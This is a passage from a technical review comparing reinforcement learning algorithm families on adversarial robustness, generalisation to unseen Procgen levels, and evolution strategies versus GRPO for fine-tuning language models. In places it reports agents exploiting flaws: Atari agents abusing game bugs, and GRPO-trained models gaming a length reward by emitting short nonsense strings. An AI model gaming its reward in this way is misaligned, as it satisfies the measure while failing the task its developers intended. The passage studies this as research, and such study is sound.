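The training rules probably mattered at least as much as evolution in leading agents to exploit flaws. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the full game score and let episodes continue after the agent lost a life. An agent whose episode ends with its first life can't benefit from jumping off the pyramid, and with clipped rewards, the points for the enemy count no more than any other gain. The researchers attribute some unusual strategies in other games to unclipped rewards. In Space Invaders, for instance, their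 best agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared.

The amount of search also mattered, since each run used 400 processors for ten hours. Even so, in most Seaquest runs the agent never learned the ordinary strategy of surfacing for air, although ES had found an obscure bug in Q*bert. To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training rules, researchers would have to train PPO and DQN on Q*bert with full scores, whole games and the same number of frames. They would need many runs of each, because ES found the million-point bug in only one run out of three.

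## Altered screens and unseen levels

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to the input, calculated from a network's own weights to mislead it. The random noise, recoloured bricks and rotated screens in the earlier experiments did not depend on the network under test. Researchers have compared how well value-based and policy-gradient agents withstand adversarial perturbations, and how well they play game levels they never saw in training. Value-based agents did worse on both tests in the early studies.

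### Calculating a misleading image

Many attacks build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from research on image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to agents that play games. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be a loss that rises as the network's output $y$ for the image $x$ gives less probability to the action it originally preferred. The attack adds to the image

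$$\eta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

so each pixel changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

A linear function shows why such small changes can have a large effect. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the attack shifts it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, because the change to every pixel moves the output in the same direction. The standard Atari input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the shift is 0.28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by only 0.0017, 168 times less. Deep networks are often close to linear for small changes in the input, so an agent that plays well through random noise may still fail under an attack.

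### DQN, TRPO and A3C under attack

Huang and colleagues trained agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using the same network design throughout. They trained five agents for each combination of game and algorithm and attacked up to three of the best. DQN outputs values, so they used a softmax to convert these to probabilities before calculating the attack.

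An attack of $\epsilon = 0.001$, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more in many cases. That change is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the image in that format would erase it. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values just before they enter the network, or use a larger $\epsilon$.

Every algorithm was vulnerable, but DQN was the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is the main early evidence that value-based agents are more brittle under attack. It comes from few agents, including only one A3C agent on Seaquest, and Huang and colleagues don't report having matched the agents' scores across algorithms. If the A3C agent on Seaquest never surfaced for air, like the A2C agents in the Atari zoo, it needed little information from the screen and would have been hard to mislead.

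The way agents choose their actions could also explain part of the gap. DQN always takes the action with the highest value, while TRPO and A3C sample actions from the probabilities their policies assign. If an attack changes the preference between two actions from 51:49 to 49:51, an agent that always takes the preferred action switches every time, whereas one that samples behaves differently in about two cases out of 100. Making the A3C and TRPO agents take their most probable action would remove this difference without retraining.

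### Perturbations that mislead other agents

Huang and colleagues also calculated perturbations from one agent and used them on another. These did less damage than direct attacks, and they worked better when the two agents shared an algorithm. But on most games, even a perturbation from a different algorithm lowered the score significantly, particularly at larger values of $\epsilon$.

If two networks had nothing in common, a perturbation made for one would act on the other roughly like random noise. The transfer suggests that agents trained with different algorithms respond to some of the same patterns of pixels. The shared network design and the game itself probably contribute to this similarity. The weaker transfer between algorithms suggests that the algorithm adds differences beyond those from the seed, which agrees with the attention profiles of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN.

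Another version of the attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. In one Pong frame, it drew a fake ball below the real one. For most combinations of game and algorithm, these changes worked almost as well on other agents as on their original target. Any competent Pong player has to follow the ball, so their success on other agents shows that the agents use the same objects, but it is weak evidence about whether their networks encode those objects in the same way.

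Sharing a family doesn't guarantee sharing a weakness. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) tested policies from several algorithms on simulated robots. For each policy it found states that misled it, then measured how many of them also misled the others. These were the results for three policy-gradient algorithms on Hopper, a one-legged robot:

| Policy under test | States found with A2C | States found with PPO | States found with TRPO |
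|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | – | 98% | 97% |
| PPO | 13% | – | 23% |

Almost everything that misled the other two policies also misled A2C's, while PPO's policy resisted most of what misled the others. The study appears to have used one policy per algorithm for each robot, so the random seed could account for some of this difference. Even so, the difference between A2C and PPO is very large for two algorithms from the same family.

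Some weaknesses may have little to do with the algorithm. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that Atari agents trained to resist attacks were still sensitive to changes in certain directions that did not depend on the policy. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cites significant transfer between algorithms as evidence of a common vulnerability.

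### Stronger attacks and better training

Later attacks made the algorithms much harder to rank. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) calculated a single pattern in advance and added it to every frame. They built the pattern by going through recorded states in which the choice of action mattered most. Whenever the current pattern failed to change the agent's action, they found the smallest addition that would, then limited the combined pattern to $\epsilon$ per pixel.

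Attacks on three different agents playing Breakout, Freeway and Pong cut performance by up to 100%, even with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The attacks on policy-based agents used a pattern calculated from a copy of the critic, although the actor chooses the moves. This probably works because the actor and critic often share their lower layers.

Testing with gradient attacks can also underestimate the harm an attacker could do. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a grid with one good exit and one bad exit. To reach either exit, the agent must pass through the same square and go right from there. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action makes it less likely to go right, and so less likely to reach the bad exit. The researchers instead trained a second policy to get the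 lowest possible reward, then altered the images so that the agent under attack imitated it. In several Atari games, this brought the reward close to the minimum.

A network may also resist direct attacks, which are computed from its own gradients, but remain easy to mislead by other means. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared models trained by reward with models trained on labelled examples. Perturbations computed from the label-trained models reduced accuracy to below 10% in most cases, including on reward-trained models, while those computed from reward-trained models left every model above 40%. Direct attacks had therefore made the reward-trained models look safer than they were. This probably doesn't explain why A3C and TRPO did better than DQN in the 2017 study, because perturbations computed from another algorithm did less damage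 there than direct ones.

The most recent direct comparison repeats the old ranking but shows why it's unreliable. *RoAd-RL* (2026) divides agents' performance under attack by their normal performance, so a score of 1 means the attack made no difference. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, DQN scored 0.793 under FGSM and 0.848 under PGD, a version of the attack that takes many small steps. PPO scored above 1 under several attacks, but it played at close to random level, and *RoAd-RL* warns against calling it robust. In a driving task, DQN scored 0.969 under FGSM and PPO scored exactly 1.000, whichever defence was used. A policy that took the same action whatever it observed would also score 1.000, so PPO's actions would need checking.

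In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022), attacks almost disabled agents trained with standard PPO, which had outscored all the other agents before the attack.

Training can greatly change an agent's resistance to adversarial perturbations, even when the basic algorithm stays the same. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) found that policies trained under such perturbations resisted later attacks better. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) introduced CAR, a robust training method that worked with both DQN and PPO. On two simulated walking tasks, Walker2d and Ant, PPO with CAR had 332% and 32% higher worst-case performance than an earlier robust version of PPO, while its normal performance was only 2.5% and 6.3% lower. On the Atari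 games BankHeist and RoadRunner, DQN with CAR withstood larger perturbations than it had trained with, while an earlier robust DQN failed.

Both families therefore seem vulnerable to attack, and how vulnerable they are depends heavily on training. DQN may have some extra weakness, but the evidence comes mainly from comparisons that didn't control for skill or for how agents choose actions.

### Procgen: training and test levels

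Atari agents train and play on nearly the same sequence of screens, so a high score may reflect memorization. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen to measure this. Its randomly generated levels differ in layout, artwork, and where and when objects appear. Researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels, usually 200 easy or 500 hard ones, and test it on levels from the full range.

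PPO agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and sometimes needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, much as in Atari. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Policy-gradient agents such as PPO can therefore perform very poorly on unseen levels.

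Cobbe and colleagues also compared PPO with Rainbow, training and testing both on the full range of levels. PPO performed much more consistently, though Rainbow was significantly better in several games. The comparison measures how quickly the algorithms learn from varied data, although people sometimes treat it as evidence about generalisation.

The comparison is also old and was hard to make fair. Rainbow learned almost nothing with its default settings. The researchers greatly improved it by running it on eight parallel workers and averaging their gradients. They suspected that the variety of levels had made its updates too noisy, but could not explain why it still did badly in some games.

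### A grid without a neural network

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) proposed that value-based agents do badly on new levels largely because they explore badly in training. They began with a five-by-five grid and stored the values in a table, so neural networks could not be the cause.

In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the top right. The agent receives a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other step. In the test, it starts in the bottom left corner. The best return is 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88 from the training start and 2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72 from the test start. An agent that never reaches the goal in the 250 steps allowed gets a return of −10.

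The best training policy uses only the top row. Suppose ordinary Q-learning explores with $\epsilon = 0.1$, taking a random action one time in ten. An agent that has learned to go right moves down by chance on 2.5% of steps. If going down never has the highest estimated value, the chance that the agent starts with four such moves in a row is about four in ten million. It can therefore play the training task perfectly while learning little about the bottom row.

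Jiang and colleagues compared this with a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ counts the steps so far and $N(s,a)$ counts the agent's past choices of $a$ in $s$. The second term is a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. In their best setting, $c$ was 45. After 1,000 steps, an action tried ten times in some state would then have a bonus of about 37, and one tried 100 times a bonus of about 12. No return in this task can exceed 2, so the rule mostly sends the agent wherever it has been least.

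All the agents quickly learned the training task, but their test results differed greatly. UCB reliably found the best route from the new start. Q-learning with random exploration did worst and varied most between runs, even at its best setting of $\epsilon = 0.9$. A policy-gradient agent, which used a different learning rule but also explored in a simple way, performed between the two.

Q-learning did poorly on the grid because of how it explores and passes rewards back, not because it learns values. Sarsa($\lambda$), a value-based relative of the Deep SARSA agent in the maze, used the same random exploration and still beat both Q-learning and the policy-gradient agent. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to updates that cover whole episodes. When an agent first finds an eight-move route to the goal, one-step Q-learning credits only the last move, and the reward may take eight trips to affect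 the first. A whole-episode update credits all eight moves at once.

### How far better exploration closed the gap

A table of counts is no use on Procgen, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice. Jiang and colleagues' method, EDE, therefore estimates what the agent doesn't know. It adds exploration to QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible returns for each action in the form of $N$ quantiles. EDE trains $M$ copies of the output layers and measures how much they disagree:

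$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(\theta_{ij}(s,a) - \bar\theta_j(s,a)\right)^2$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is copy $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$ and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average over the copies. The agent adds a multiple of $\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ to each action's value before choosing.

Suppose there are two copies, each predicting two quantiles of the return. For one action, both copies predict 0 and 10. For another, one copy predicts 4 and 4, and the other predicts 6 and 6. Both actions have an average value of 5. The first action is risky, but the copies agree about the risk, so their disagreement is 0. Their disagreement about the second action is 1, so the agent tries that action to learn more about it.

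Jiang and colleagues trained EDE on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game and tested it on the full range of levels. Its median score was nearly three times QR-DQN's. They compared it with PPO and with IDAAC, a version of PPO that uses separate networks for the policy and the value. These are the average test scores in six games:

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
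| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 49.6 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

Across the 16 games, EDE beat PPO in eight and lost in eight. It beat IDAAC in five and lost in 11, but IDAAC's settings were tuned for each game, while EDE's were tuned only on Bigfish. Better exploration therefore closed most of the gap on average, but value-based agents remained far behind in some games. Jiang and colleagues single out Chaser, Heist, Maze and Miner, which they think require long-term planning.

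In Miner, EDE scored only 1.1 on the training levels, against PPO's 11.7, so it had failed to learn the game. Heist is a clearer case of poor generalisation. The two agents scored almost the same in training (7.2 for EDE and 7.1 for PPO), but on new levels EDE fell to 1.5 and PPO to 2.5.

The researchers also tested other explanations. They trained DQN and PPO on a single level of each game and compared them on the ten games that both could learn. DQN did about as well as PPO and usually learned slightly faster, so its difficulty comes from learning many levels at once. Telling the network which level it was playing did not improve training. QR-DQN, which predicts a range of returns, did better than DQN, but exploration produced the largest gains.

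The kind of exploration also matters. Plain DQN did worse with a bonus for total uncertainty than with random exploration. Total uncertainty includes randomness in outcomes as well as the agent's lack of knowledge.

EDE also outscored Rainbow and PPO on Crafter, a survival game with a new world in every episode, with 11.7% against 4.3% for Rainbow and 4.6% for PPO. According to their list of settings, Jiang and colleagues also changed how Rainbow predicts returns, doubled the batch size and removed prioritised replay, although they say they changed only its exploration. Some of the gain could come from these other changes.

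### Equal training scores, different test scores

Much of EDE's advantage comes from learning the training levels better. In Bigfish, for example, it scored 27.5 on the training levels and PPO 9.2. To find out whether value-based agents generalise worse, we need games in which agents from both families did about equally well in training. Jiang and colleagues' published averages include several. The table shows the training score followed by the test score, with PPG, the phasic policy gradient method, as a second policy-gradient algorithm:

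| Game | EDE | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BossFight | 10.6 → 10.0 | 11.1 → 10.3 | 10.4 → 9.8 |
| Climber | 10.0 → 5.7 | 10.2 → 2.8 | 10.2 → 8.3 |
| Jumper | 9.0 → 5.7 | 8.7 → 5.9 | 8.7 → 6.3 |
| Ninja | 9.1 → 6.1 | 8.9 → 6.6 | 8.9 → 6.8 |

In BossFight, all three methods lost little on new levels. EDE, the value-based method, lost slightly more than the others in Jumper and Ninja. In Climber, the two policy-gradient methods, PPG and IDAAC, differed more from each other than either did from EDE. These are only four games, chosen afterwards, and the PPG and IDAAC scores come from earlier experiments. The results suggest that a value-based agent may have a small disadvantage on new levels once it has learned the training levels, but the choice of method within a family can matter more.

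Lyle and colleagues provide other evidence that the weakness depends on training. After finding that value-based networks share less between states than policy-gradient networks, they used *distillation*, which trains another network to copy a finished agent's policy. Distillation improved performance on new Procgen levels and made agents more robust to changes in their input. A policy found by value-based training can therefore generalise better in a new network than in the one that first learned it.

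*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) improves value-based training by limiting how far errors in the value estimates can amplify one another. It reports better results than PPO on unseen levels, especially in games whose screens and layouts vary widely. However, the PPO scores came from the original Procgen study, and policy-gradient methods such as IDAAC had since improved on them considerably. The result shows that value-based agents can compete with standard PPO, but not that they match the best policy-gradient methods.

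Better exploration might also help policy-gradient agents. *Explore-Go* (2024) combines PPO with a second agent that explores Procgen levels to find unfamiliar states, ignoring the score. To measure how much of the remaining difference comes from the learning rule, researchers could give QR-DQN and PPO the same exploring agent and compare their test scores at equal training scores.

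## Evolution strategies and policy gradients in language models

Developers now use policy-gradient methods to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, and since 2025 several groups have also tried ES for this task. Their experiments compare the two families on networks more than a thousand times larger than the standard Atari network. They do not test the third family, value-based methods such as DQN.

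### GRPO: a policy gradient without a critic

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RL terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. In most of these experiments, the model receives a reward only at the end, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

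Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

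Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answers more probable, including tokens that contributed nothing. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the method learns nothing from that prompt.

Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the original model. They measure the movement with the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities to their answers and grows as the probabilities become more different.

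### Evolving billions of weights with 30 copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the weights of models with up to eight billion of them. In each iteration they scored 30 perturbed copies of the model on the training prompts and updated the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$ before scaling by $\sigma$, and $Z_i$ is its score after standardising the 30 scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. GRPO standardises rewards in much the same way, but it compares several answers from one model, whereas ES compares several models.

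Storing thirty sets of noise for billions of weights would take too much memory, so Qiu and colleagues stored only the random seed of each copy, which the program uses to regenerate the same noise. The program adds the noise one layer at a time and subtracts it after scoring the copy. Since ES computes no gradients, training needs little more memory than running the model.

Several earlier ES experiments used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights, so it is surprising that 30 copies are enough. Qiu and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning a pretrained model depends on relatively few of the billions of available directions. The population needed also depends on the form of the reward. Cho and Han note in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that training with right-or-wrong rewards often needs about 30 copies,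 while a graded reward works with a population of one. When rewards are right-or-wrong, two perturbed models can easily get the same score, and comparing them then gives no direction for the update.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES reached 37.3%, while GRPO reached 14.8% at best.

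That gap probably reflects a weak GRPO baseline. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same task with the same ES code but a different GRPO implementation. ES reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. In the first version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu's group claimed to outperform "existing RL fine-tuning methods". In the later conference version, they changed this to "established RL implementations".

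### Equal accuracy on four tasks

For the question of style and representation, it helps that the two methods can score about equally. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used this to compare what each method does to the network. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion weights, on Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training prompts. ES used 30 copies, and GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt without a KL penalty. These are the accuracies after training on one task alone:

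| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

On Countdown and BoolQ, ES at 100 steps comes within a point of GRPO, so these two tasks are close to a matched-score comparison. However, Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO at 100 steps and 11 times as much at 300. ES also had far more attempts to learn from, since its 30 copies had written 600,000 answers per task by step 100, compared with about 40,000 for GRPO.

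### How far the weights moved

Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES steps per task, and compared each network's weights with those of the original model. They used three measures:

- The *norm* of the change is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights.
- *Sparsity* is the share of weights that moved by no more than 0.00001.
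- *Stable rank* estimates how many independent directions the change to a weight matrix uses. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so it is 1 if one direction accounts for everything and equals the number of directions if all are equally strong.

| After training on | Norm, ES | Norm, GRPO | Near-zero changes, ES | Near-zero changes, GRPO | Stable rank, ES | Stable rank, GRPO |
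|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 | 3.8% | 88.0% | 1,100 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 122.76 | 1.15 | 2.9% | 88.0% | 1,090 | 70 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 1.65 | 2.4% | 87.7% | 1,084 | 89 |
| BoolQ | 173.00 | 1.84 | 2.1% | 87.7% | 1,078 | 103 |

ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO for the same accuracy on Countdown. The sparsity figures exaggerate how differently the two methods distribute their changes, because the threshold is the same for both and GRPO's changes are so small. GRPO's update has a norm of 1.00, which over four billion weights is a typical change of 0.000016 per weight. If those changes had followed a bell curve across all the weights, about 47% would still have fallen under the threshold. The measured 88% shows that GRPO does concentrate its changes, but much of the contrast with ES comes from the size of the updates. Stable rank doesn't depend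 on size, so it is better evidence that GRPO's update is narrow and the ES update broad.

Hoy and colleagues tested whether these two distant networks were separate solutions with bad networks in between. They mixed the two sets of weights in the proportions 75:25, 50:50 and 25:75 and measured each mixture's accuracy. Accuracy changed smoothly from one network to the other, and some mixtures beat both originals. They found no *loss barrier*, meaning a region between the networks where performance collapses.

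They also started from the original model and gradually moved its weights in the direction of each method's total weight change. In the GRPO direction, accuracy on the trained task rose within a very short distance and fell soon after the weights passed those of the GRPO-trained model. In the ES direction, it rose slowly over a much longer distance. On tasks that neither method had trained on, moving in the ES direction hurt performance about as much as moving in a random direction. The GRPO direction hurt performance more per unit of distance, but GRPO training had moved the weights very little.

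### Why ES drifts: a random walk

Hoy and colleagues attribute the large norm to noise that ES never removes. If a direction in weight space has no effect on the reward, the 30 scores don't depend on the noise in that direction, but the update still adds up that noise, weighted by the scores.

For a single weight, the step is $\frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_i Z_i \varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws with variance 1. Given the scores, its variance is

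$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{N^2} \times N = \frac{\alpha^2}{N}$$

because standardised scores always have squares that sum to $N$. Adding up the $d$ weights gives an expected squared length of $\alpha^2 d / N$ per step. Steps in unrelated directions add their squared lengths, so after $T$ steps

$$\mathbb E\left[\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert^2\right] = \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

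The formula has nothing to fit, since all four numbers are known before training. For the run on Countdown, $\alpha$ = 0.00075, $d$ = 4 billion, $T$ = 100 and $N$ = 30. The squared norm should be 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500, so the norm should be about 87, and the measured value is 87.28. With the exact number of weights, the formula also predicts the later measurements:

| Total ES steps | Predicted norm | Measured norm |
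|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.9 | 87.28 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 |

In longer runs of 500 steps, the squared norm under ES grew linearly, at a rate 3.6% below the prediction for Qwen and 2.4% above it for a three-billion-weight Llama model. GRPO's norm levelled off within about 50 steps. The main exceptions to the linear growth under ES were the small sets of weights that rescale the activity between layers. Many of these moved quickly at first and then stopped, as they would if the task constrained them.

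Almost all the movement is therefore noise, much as the GA's Atari filters may have been mostly accumulated mutations. ES can still learn because useful movement points the same way at every step, so it adds up faster than noise. If the reward depends on a single direction and the scores contain no other noise, the average step along that direction is $\alpha$. After 100 steps, the useful movement is 0.075, which is tiny compared with the total movement of 87 but much larger than the noise of about 0.002 in the same direction.

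The total weight changes made by ES and GRPO are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.0001 after the first task. However, this is about six times the 0.000016 typical of two unrelated directions in four billion dimensions, and it rose to 0.00027 after the fourth task. The two methods therefore seem to share a small part of what they change, though noise in the ES changes obscures it. This would also explain why mixing the two networks does not harm performance on the trained tasks.

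The weight measurements can't show whether the two networks represent their inputs differently. Two networks can have very different weights but nearly the same hidden activity if the weights differ in directions that hardly affect it. Halvagal and colleagues analyzed hidden activity in DQN and PPO, but Hoy and colleagues compared only weights and outputs.

### Effects on tasks outside the training

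A direction that has no effect on Countdown may affect something else. Hoy and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks not used in training. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and IFEval checks whether a model follows formatting instructions.

| | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
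| After all four tasks | 73.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Change | −3.7 | +0.8 | +2.2 | −1.3 |

Training with ES reduced general knowledge, while training with GRPO did not. MMLU has 14,042 questions and the ES score fell after every task, so the loss in these results is too large to be sampling error. The IFEval results favor ES, but they are much weaker evidence because the benchmark has only 541 prompts, which gives a score near 80% a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone. The published table does not report the spread between seeds for either benchmark.

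Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each stage of training changed the model's answers on the other three tasks, relative to the change on the task it was learning. They measured change as the KL divergence between the models before and after the stage. The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11. The difference between the averages is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so three seeds are too few to establish that ES changes answers on other tasks more than GRPO does.

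Individual results varied even more. Mathematics training with ES changed the chemistry answers by 0.27, 0.31 and 1.28 in the three runs. With GRPO, chemistry training changed the BoolQ answers by between 0.03 and 4.43, the latter higher than any value for ES. The change can also improve accuracy. For example, ES raised chemistry accuracy from about 64% to 69% before any chemistry training, whereas GRPO barely changed it.

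### The dispute over forgetting

Researchers had already disagreed about whether ES makes a model forget. Qiu and colleagues found a lower KL divergence from the original model with ES than with GRPO, and took this as a sign that ES preserves what the model knows. Abdi and colleagues found more forgetting with ES when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO, but with ES it kept falling after Countdown accuracy levelled off at around 200 steps, and ended about 10% below its peak.

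The number of steps explains part of the disagreement. According to the random-walk formula, steps taken after the model has learned the task add only noise. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of tasks, ES with 300 steps per task lost much of what it had learned earlier, while ES with 100 steps was much more stable. Even with 100 steps, though, Countdown accuracy over three seeds fell from 74.5% after the first task to 64.9% after the fourth, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. In the single run with Llama, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while accuracy with GRPO rose slightly.

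The number of training steps can't explain Qiu and colleagues' result, though, because they trained for 1,000 iterations, more than the 500 over which Abdi and colleagues measured the drift in weights. The more likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues calculated the KL divergence on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, where the reward constrains the model's answers, while Abdi and colleagues tested a task that the reward didn't cover. Hoy and colleagues found both results. After Countdown training, ES had changed the Countdown answers less than GRPO had (0.21 against 0.38), but it had changed the chemistry and BoolQ answers more.

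Model size is a weaker explanation. Qiu and colleagues used a model with seven billion weights, and Abdi and colleagues used one with 1.5 billion. Under the formula, total drift grows with model size, but the typical drift of each weight, $\alpha\sqrt{T/N}$, doesn't. *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), the main reply to Abdi and colleagues, found no significant effect of size between 1.5 billion and seven billion weights.

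Schweighofer and colleagues, including Qiu, confirmed that ES training on Countdown harms performance on other tasks, but found that the harm often goes away. In one run with a three-billion-weight model, HellaSwag accuracy dropped by 8 points over the first 300 iterations and returned to its original level by the end. They call this drift rather than forgetting. The random walk allows such recoveries because, even as its total distance from the original weights keeps growing, if a task depends on only a few directions, the walk can easily return along those.

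The training task also matters. When they trained on GSM8K (school mathematics) or ProofWriter (logical reasoning), ES caused no pronounced forgetting on average. GRPO, which they ran with a KL penalty, caused considerable forgetting after training on ProofWriter, mostly in school mathematics. Across all their combinations of models and tasks, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

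The clearest support for the random-walk explanation comes from changing the population. The formula has $N$ in the denominator, so more copies should mean less drift and less harm:

| ES population | Change on Countdown | Average change on six other tasks | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 | 4.7 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 | 1.9 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 | 1.8 |

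The average harm disappeared with larger populations, and Countdown accuracy improved slightly. How much harm a population of 30 normally does is less certain, because the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average. A population of 256 also takes more than eight times as much computation, so Schweighofer and colleagues tried a less demanding method, *anchored weight decay*, which pulls the weights back towards the original model during training. It stabilised performance on the other tasks about as well as a large population did, without reducing accuracy on Countdown.

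*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from an independent group, attributes the earlier results to overfitting to small training sets. Abdi and colleagues had used 200 examples. Ba and colleagues found that the largest ES changes, a small share of the total, accounted for the gains on the trained task, and that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings despite a large drift. The overfitting and random-walk explanations could both be partly right, but they make different predictions. With the number of steps and the population size fixed, adding training examples should reduce forgetting if overfitting causes it, but would not shorten the random walk.

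### Short answers and nonsense

Qiu and colleagues also compared how the two methods behave when the reward leaves room for bad behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer briefly, with the reward

$$R = -\left|\mathrm{len}(y) - \mathrm{len}(s)\right|$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $s$ is the shortest correct one, and len counts characters. For "Name one primary color", $s$ might be "Red". The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so any three characters score as well as "Red".

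GRPO sometimes exploited this when it had no KL penalty or a weak one, and produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties prevented it. ES had no penalty and never did this. These are the averages and standard deviations over four runs for some of the settings, on a scale where a higher reward is better:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Nonsense answers |
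|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
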